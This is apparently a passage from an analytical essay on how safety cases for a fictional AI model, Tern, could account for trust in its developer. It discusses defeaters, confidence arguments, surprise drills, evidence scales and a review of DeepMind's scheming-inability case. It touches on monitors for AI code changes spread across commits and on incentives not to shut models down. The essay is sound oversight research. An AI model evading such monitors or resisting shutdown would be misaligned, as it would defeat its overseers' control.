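Using independent assessors, the most common answer to all these problems, removes one motive for leniency but does not ensure thoroughness. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems, yet it supported work it had not read. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had a better method, because they set out to write counter-cases against the argument they were reading. Leveson recommends something similar, and an assessor of Northmoor's organisation could use the same method.

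Published criteria would limit what a biased judge could do. Both courts considered largely the same conduct by Anthropic, and the definition of a supply-chain risk accounted for much of the difference between their rulings. By late July, Congress was considering a defence bill that would narrow the criteria by forbidding the department to designate an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). But published criteria also show companies what to imitate, so a regulator could publish its questions and keep secret which records it would ask for as proof.

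A right of appeal helps only if it works quickly enough. Anthropic waited almost six months for its final judgment in California. It won temporary protection there on 26 March, but the appeals court refused such protection in April. The appeals court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military decisions during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. A mistaken finding could put a small developer out of business before any court ruled. A mistaken finding in a developer's favour is even harder to correct, because the people it endangers may not know about it or have a right to appeal.

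Expiry dates would force someone to reassess the developer. Boeing's authority had an expiry date, and in 2022 the FAA renewed it for three years instead of the usual five. A shorter term is a useful warning, but Boeing could be fairly sure of some kind of renewal, because ending the authority would have disrupted one of the world's two main makers of large airliners. An expiry date has little effect on a company when the regulator can't realistically refuse to renew.

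### Whether a good record can count for nothing

The most ambitious safeguard would let a developer's record weaken a safety case but not strengthen it, roughly as in Barrett and colleagues' third counter-case. Northmoor could not then get lighter supervision by making its record look good.

As a theory of evidence, the rule is inconsistent. Before reviewers see a developer's record, their confidence must equal the average of what it would be after a bad record and after a good one, with each weighted by how likely it is. If S means that Northmoor will keep its safeguards:

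P(S) = P(bad) × P(S | bad) + P(good) × P(S | good)

Suppose that reviewers start out 90% confident, expect a 20% chance of a bad record, and would be 70% confident after seeing one. Their confidence after a good record must then be:

(0.9 − 0.2 × 0.7) ÷ 0.8 = 95%

If a bad record would lower reviewers' confidence, a good one must raise it, though possibly by very little. If reviewers expected only a 2% chance of a bad record, for example, a good one could raise their confidence from 90% to 90.4%. Where nearly every developer has a good record, reviewers can therefore give a good record much less weight than a bad one without contradicting themselves, but they must give it some weight.

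The rule is easier to defend if it means that a good record cannot replace test evidence. Suppose that a safety case succeeds only if its test evidence is sound and the company does what it promises, and that the two are independent. If reviewers are 95% confident in the tests and 80% confident in the company, they can be 76% confident in the whole case. If a better record raised their confidence in the company to 99%, the total would rise to about 94%. Even a perfect record could not raise it above 95%, because the doubt about the tests would remain. Northmoor would get credit for its conduct on the claims that depend on it, but would still have to do the same testing of Tern.

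Even this version would discourage developers from disclosing incidents unless reviewers treated concealing an incident as worse than having one. A strict rule would also treat a company with no history the same as one that had behaved well for years, so the managers of a developer with a terrible record could start again under a new name. Reviewers can avoid this by treating a missing record as a reason for doubt that the newcomer has to address.

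A regulator would also struggle to apply the rule to its own inspectors. If it has a fixed number of them and sends more to developers with bad records, the good ones receive fewer visits, which is a reward in all but name. It could prevent this from going too far by setting a minimum for everyone. In the earlier example, where 5% of a developer's documents had become misleading, the regulator would need to check about 59 a year to have a 95% chance of finding one:

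ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

It would have to check that many at every developer, however trusted, and pay for enough inspectors to do it.

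## Five ways to write a judgment of the developer into a safety case

The effect of inspectors' findings about a developer depends on where they go in the safety case. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three components. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects them. A judgment of Northmoor could be a claim, a doubt about a claim, or a rule that reviewers apply from outside the case.

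| Design | Where it sits | Who supplies it | Which positions could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | Among the claims of the main argument | Northmoor, with evidence | The organisational view; the outside-checks view, if outsiders supply the evidence |
| Confidence argument | Beside the main argument, as claims about its evidence and reasoning | Northmoor writes it and reviewers challenge it | The organisational and outside-checks views; the system-only view, because the main argument stays about Tern |
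| Standing defeater | Attached to a claim, as a doubt that evidence must answer | Reviewers or a regulator raise it and Northmoor answers | The organisational and outside-checks views; the system-only view, if the doubt concerns one specific claim |
| Scale | Outside the case, as a rule about how much evidence a claim needs | A regulator sets it and outsiders supply the extra evidence | The outside-checks view; the licensing view |
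| Entry condition | Before the case | A regulator | The licensing view; the system-only view, because company matters stay out of the case |

### A premise in the main argument

The simplest design adds a claim about Northmoor to the argument for Tern. Barrett and colleagues give an example of such a claim in their 2025 paper on confidence, where they expand part of the cyber inability template. The claim is that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support it, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and following an emergency procedure. A further statement is that the developer carries out these steps without delay between them, since otherwise it could complete every step on time and still miss the seven-day deadline.

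Northmoor could similarly claim that it will take Tern offline within seven days of a serious incident, and cite a drill as evidence. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes that every claim in a safety argument be about the system or its parts, to keep the argument focused on what causes or prevents harm. Northmoor's claim may break this rule because it is about the company. But the company's response team helps prevent harm from Tern, so the claim would satisfy the rule if "the system" included the people who run it.

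Drawing the boundary that widely can be necessary. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to write a safety case for a fictional robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They couldn't make the case as first framed, but it became feasible after they expanded the system to include how the company developed software and learned from experience, and narrowed the decision to whether to keep investing in safety controls.

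A premise is useful only if events could prove it false. The robot maker's case had borrowed Google DeepMind's assumption that a company's oversight works as well on AI as on employees. Barrett and colleagues withdrew the assumption because no measurement was relevant to it, and remarked that "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". They replaced it with the share of deliberately planted harmful code changes that the company's checks catch. "Northmoor will keep monitoring in place" is almost as vague as the assumption they withdrew, while "Staff read every flagged conversation within a day" is specific enough to be proved false.

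### A separate argument about confidence

Hawkins and colleagues would put most facts about Northmoor into a second document, called a confidence argument. The safety argument would contain the reasons why Tern is safe, and the confidence argument would contain the reasons why readers should believe the safety argument. The two connect at marked points, wherever the safety argument uses an inference, background information or evidence.

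One of these points would be the report on Tern's bioweapon tests. In the confidence argument, Northmoor would have to show that the report is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and appropriate as evidence for this claim. For each, Northmoor would give reasons for confidence, list the gaps in what it knows, and explain why the remaining gaps are acceptable. A gap can be acceptable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument barely depends on it.

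Hawkins and colleagues illustrate both reasons with an insulin pump that a patient might tamper with. They argue that patients are generally responsible and that nobody has reported tampering. They also argue that the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The first answer is partly a judgment of the patients' character, while the second holds even if some patients are irresponsible. Northmoor should prefer the second kind of answer. For example, it could show that an outside laboratory automatically received every test transcript, so it would have been difficult to leave out the bad ones.

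The confidence argument cannot include general "confidence raising" material. Northmoor could add a safety award or a favourable staff survey only if it affected a particular step in the argument. It would have to answer narrower questions, such as whether the testers followed the procedure and tested the right version, and whether anyone altered the results before analysis. Reviewers could answer these three questions without deciding whether Northmoor is a good company.

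Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share the same gap. The arguments about Tern would share one, because Northmoor supplies the test results, the version records and the incident log.

Defending every step of a large safety case may be too much work, so the method's designers would let developers concentrate on the most important steps. Northmoor might choose the ones it could defend most easily. Patrick Graydon, one of the designers, later wrote in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that people interpret the "context" entries in safety cases, which record background information, in several ways, and that this could lead to misplaced confidence. If Northmoor listed "the company has an incident-response team" as context, some readers would treat it as a condition of Tern's safety and others as a description of the company.

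### A doubt that stays open until evidence answers it

A reviewer could instead attach a written doubt, called a defeater, to Northmoor's claim about taking Tern offline. Assurance 2.0, the method used in the external review of Google DeepMind's case, has three types of defeater. The table gives an example of each, assuming Northmoor supports the claim with a successful drill.

| Type | What it challenges | Example |
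|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Northmoor left an earlier model online for a month after a serious incident |
| Undermining | The evidence | Someone edited the log of the drill |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | Managers announced the drill in advance, so it says little about a real emergency |

All three concern particular events, and Northmoor could answer each without proving that it is honest in general. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how a safety case's authors can respond to doubts by adding new claims or evidence, or by concluding that a doubt does not apply.

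According to the 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues, if investigators confirm a defeater or cannot settle it, the claim it targets counts as unsupported. The same goes for every claim above it, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. Northmoor would therefore have to answer the doubt with evidence rather than stay silent.

That paper recommends three rounds of searching for defeaters, one by the team writing the case, one by colleagues who did not work on it, and one by outsiders. A regulator could turn some of the defeaters they find into standing defeaters, which every developer would have to answer and then answer again at fixed intervals. "Managers will not follow the emergency procedure under commercial pressure" would be a good candidate, since commercial pressure applies to the whole industry.

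The paper also estimates how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold. Fifty copies of a small OpenAI model played experts, such as economists and policy analysts, and their answers were combined. The estimate was 67% for the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. But seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, which suggests that the method hardly distinguished between the defeaters. Agreement between copies of the same model is also weak evidence of accuracy. A surprise drill at Northmoor would be more informative than a percentage like this.

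The main difficulty is that a serious search finds more doubts than a developer can answer. The robot maker's case listed 18 defeaters after a 12-week trial, and only one had been resolved. Its authors point out that an open defeater does not mean the case will fail, and their exercise was unfinished. But a developer with a release date would be tempted to relabel its open doubts as minor "residual" ones, which may stay in the case if someone assesses and accepts the risk. Outside reviewers should therefore decide which doubts are minor.

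Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a doubt should raise confidence above its earlier level or only restore it. If the answer could have counted against Northmoor, a favorable one should raise confidence at least slightly above that level, for the same reason that a good record must count for something.

### A scale from trust to evidence

Safety standards already require more evidence for more dangerous systems. The car industry's scale depends on how severe a failure would be, how often people would be exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses the same three factors to conclude that Google DeepMind's case needed great rigour, and recommends giving reviewers more access as decisions become more critical. Neither scale depends on trust in the developer.

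A regulator could add trust as a further factor. For the claim that Northmoor acts on incidents, an invented scale might look like this:

| What outsiders know | What the regulator requires |
|---|---|
| Northmoor responded on time throughout the past year | Its own incident log and one surprise drill a year |
| Northmoor has no record | The log and a surprise drill every quarter |
| Northmoor recently failed, or made an unexplained change | Evaluators on site who can suspend Tern themselves |

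As with test results, outside evidence adds little unless it could have contradicted Northmoor. A surprise drill could do that, but an outsider who only rereads Northmoor's log would probably approve it whether or not Northmoor was right. A scale that gave credit for outside reports regardless of what they could have detected would treat the two as equal.

Defenders of the system-only view would object that two developers with identical models should need identical evidence. A more practical problem is that the scale would make little difference for a model like Tern, because, as Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out, the most critical systems may need the maximum effort in any case. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, even a trusted developer should have evaluators on site. The scale would be more useful for models that could do moderate harm, where a good record could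 reasonably save a developer some work.

### A condition for reading the case at all

With an entry condition, such as a licence, a regulator judges Northmoor before reviewers open the safety case for Tern, so the judgment is not part of the argument.

The condition can be about how the developer is organized rather than its character. In their study of understanding, Barrett and colleagues require three things before anyone starts their procedure: an existing safety case, a named decision with an accountable decision-maker, and a statement of what the decision is for and what an error would cost. A regulator could also require a named team with the power to take the model offline. An inspector could confirm this in an afternoon, whereas establishing "good repute" might take years of hearings.

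An entry condition discards information because it records only a yes or no. Reviewers would learn that Northmoor had a response team, but not that the team had missed its deadline in two of five drills. The condition would therefore work best for rejecting applications that lack something essential. A confidence argument or a standing defeater would have to address the team's quality.

### When a decision-maker may rely on someone else's judgment

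Whoever approves Tern will not understand every part of the case. The same study of understanding distinguishes two ways of accepting a part. With direct grasp, the decision-maker can personally reconstruct and defend the reasoning. With warranted deference, the decision-maker cannot, but understands what the part contributes and has "defensible grounds to trust the grasp of those who produced it". The decision-maker must state those grounds in writing. Being able to predict what would follow if the expert were wrong also helps.

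The record is a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry says how well the person grasps the item and whether the decision depends on grasping it. If the decision doesn't depend on it, the person may accept the ignorance. Otherwise, they must learn more, defer with a stated reason, or not decide. For Tern, the register might include:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Entry |
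|---|---|---|---|
| How software sends flagged conversations to staff | Role only | No, only on whether they arrive | Ignorance accepted |
| Whether the bioweapon questions were hard enough | Partial | Yes | Deferred to two outside biologists who wrote and ran their own questions |
| Whether Northmoor can take Tern offline in time | Partial | Yes | Deferred to the named members of the response team, after outsiders watched two surprise drills |

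Deference is improper where nobody has the relevant expertise. The robot maker planned to search an AI's whole history of code changes for harmful features spread across several changes. This control had no standard precedent, so the authors ruled out deference and said the company would have to establish from first principles how well it worked. Some of Northmoor's safeguards may be equally new. An approver could not accept those on an experienced engineer's word, since the engineer's experience would be with different safeguards.

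Long chains of deference are another problem. A chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the person at the top could show that such a chain is justified. They propose a test in which the decision-maker is told that the technical team did not understand a risk either, and is asked how that would change the decision.

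Warranted deference is mainly about competence. The biologists' expertise is a reason to trust their view of the questions, but Northmoor's engineers could fully understand a fault and still conceal it. An approver who relies on people with a stake in the release therefore also needs evidence of their candour. In the register above, outsiders provide that evidence by watching the drills.

### Northmoor disbands its response team

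Three months after Tern goes on sale, Northmoor disbands the team that investigates incidents and can take the model offline. The company says its on-call engineers will take over this work. This could be careless cost-cutting or a sensible reorganisation, and Tern has not changed.

The change can still make the release unacceptable. Suppose approvers thought Northmoor was 10% likely to drop its other safeguards during the year, and that the team would have taken Tern offline within a week if it did. With the earlier risk figures, the yearly risk of a disaster was about 7 × 10⁻⁸, within the limit of 10⁻⁷. If the engineers would take eight weeks, the risk rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the limit.

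None of the designs can respond to a change until someone notices it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers specify what would trigger a new assessment, such as model updates, jumps in capability and changes in the scope of deployment. Under the stricter rule in the robot maker's case, the coding agent loses the right to add code to products whenever its model, supporting software or permissions change. Neither list includes changes in staff. Northmoor's case would need to name the response team and its powers as part of the approved configuration, so that disbanding the team counted as a change to the system.

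If it did, the five designs would respond as follows.

| Design | What happens to the conclusion | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | It no longer follows if the premise named the team; a vague premise about "responding to incidents" survives on paper | A new premise about the engineers, with evidence |
| Confidence argument | It rests on a drill that is still accurately reported but involved people who have left | A new drill with the engineers |
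| Standing defeater | It becomes unsupported as soon as reviewers reopen the doubt | Evidence that the engineers met the deadline in a surprise drill |
| Scale | It stands for now, but Northmoor owes more outside evidence | Evaluators on site with the power to suspend Tern |
| Entry condition | It stands if the condition applied only on entry; if the condition is continuous, the approval lapses | A new finding by the regulator |

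The confidence argument shows the problem most clearly. The old drill report is still trustworthy, because nobody falsified it, but it is no longer appropriate evidence for a claim about the engineers. The decision-maker's register would also show this, because it recorded deference to named people who no longer do the job.

The standing defeater has the strongest effect, but it still gives Northmoor a fair way to recover, because the engineers should be able to pass the drill if the reorganisation was sensible. Extra inspection under the scale would mostly confirm that the team was gone, and would replace the lost protection only if the evaluators could suspend Tern themselves.

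Marking a conclusion "unsupported" does not take a model offline, so a regulator would also need a rule about what happens next. Under the robot maker's rule, for example, the changed agent may propose code but not add it to products until it passes its checks again. A regulator could similarly require Northmoor to restrict Tern to verified customers until the engineers passed their drill. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of successive versions of each safety case, which would let an auditor see when the doubt reopened and how long Northmoor took to answer it.

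### Whether this only renames trust

A sceptic could say that every design ultimately depends on somebody believing Northmoor's records or the outsider who checked them, and that calling this belief a premise or an answered defeater changes nothing. A reader can test this objection by looking for cases where the formal result would differ from their own opinion of the company.

If Northmoor disbands the team, a reviewer who has admired Northmoor for years may assume that it has made sensible arrangements, and an informal judgment would stay the same. A confidence argument or standing defeater would require that reviewer to record that no evidence covers the engineers. Conversely, a reviewer who dislikes a developer would have to accept its answer if outsiders had watched its staff take the model offline on time. These two designs do more than rename trust, because the result depends on an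 event and not on the reviewer's opinion.

The objection succeeds against looser versions of the other three. A premise that Northmoor "takes safety seriously", a scale based on an overall grade, and an entry condition of "good repute" would all depend on the opinion of whoever applied them.

Even the specific designs require some trust. An outsider who reports watching a drill on 3 March could be lying or mistaken, but a false report of the drill would be easier to expose than a false statement that Northmoor is responsible. A developer may also promise to measure something and never do so. The robot maker's case replaced its untestable assumption with a measurable quantity, but its authors had not yet set a target for that quantity or gathered the evidence.

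A better layout will not help if nobody reads the document carefully. Richard Hawkins, who was lead author on the 2011 proposal, argued in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that improving how people produce safety cases would achieve more than new notations and tools. QinetiQ supported the Nimrod safety case without reading it, and could have signed a confidence argument the same way. In their study of understanding, Barrett and colleagues devised a check, not yet tried, in which an expert plants errors in the safety case and the person about to approve it has to find them.
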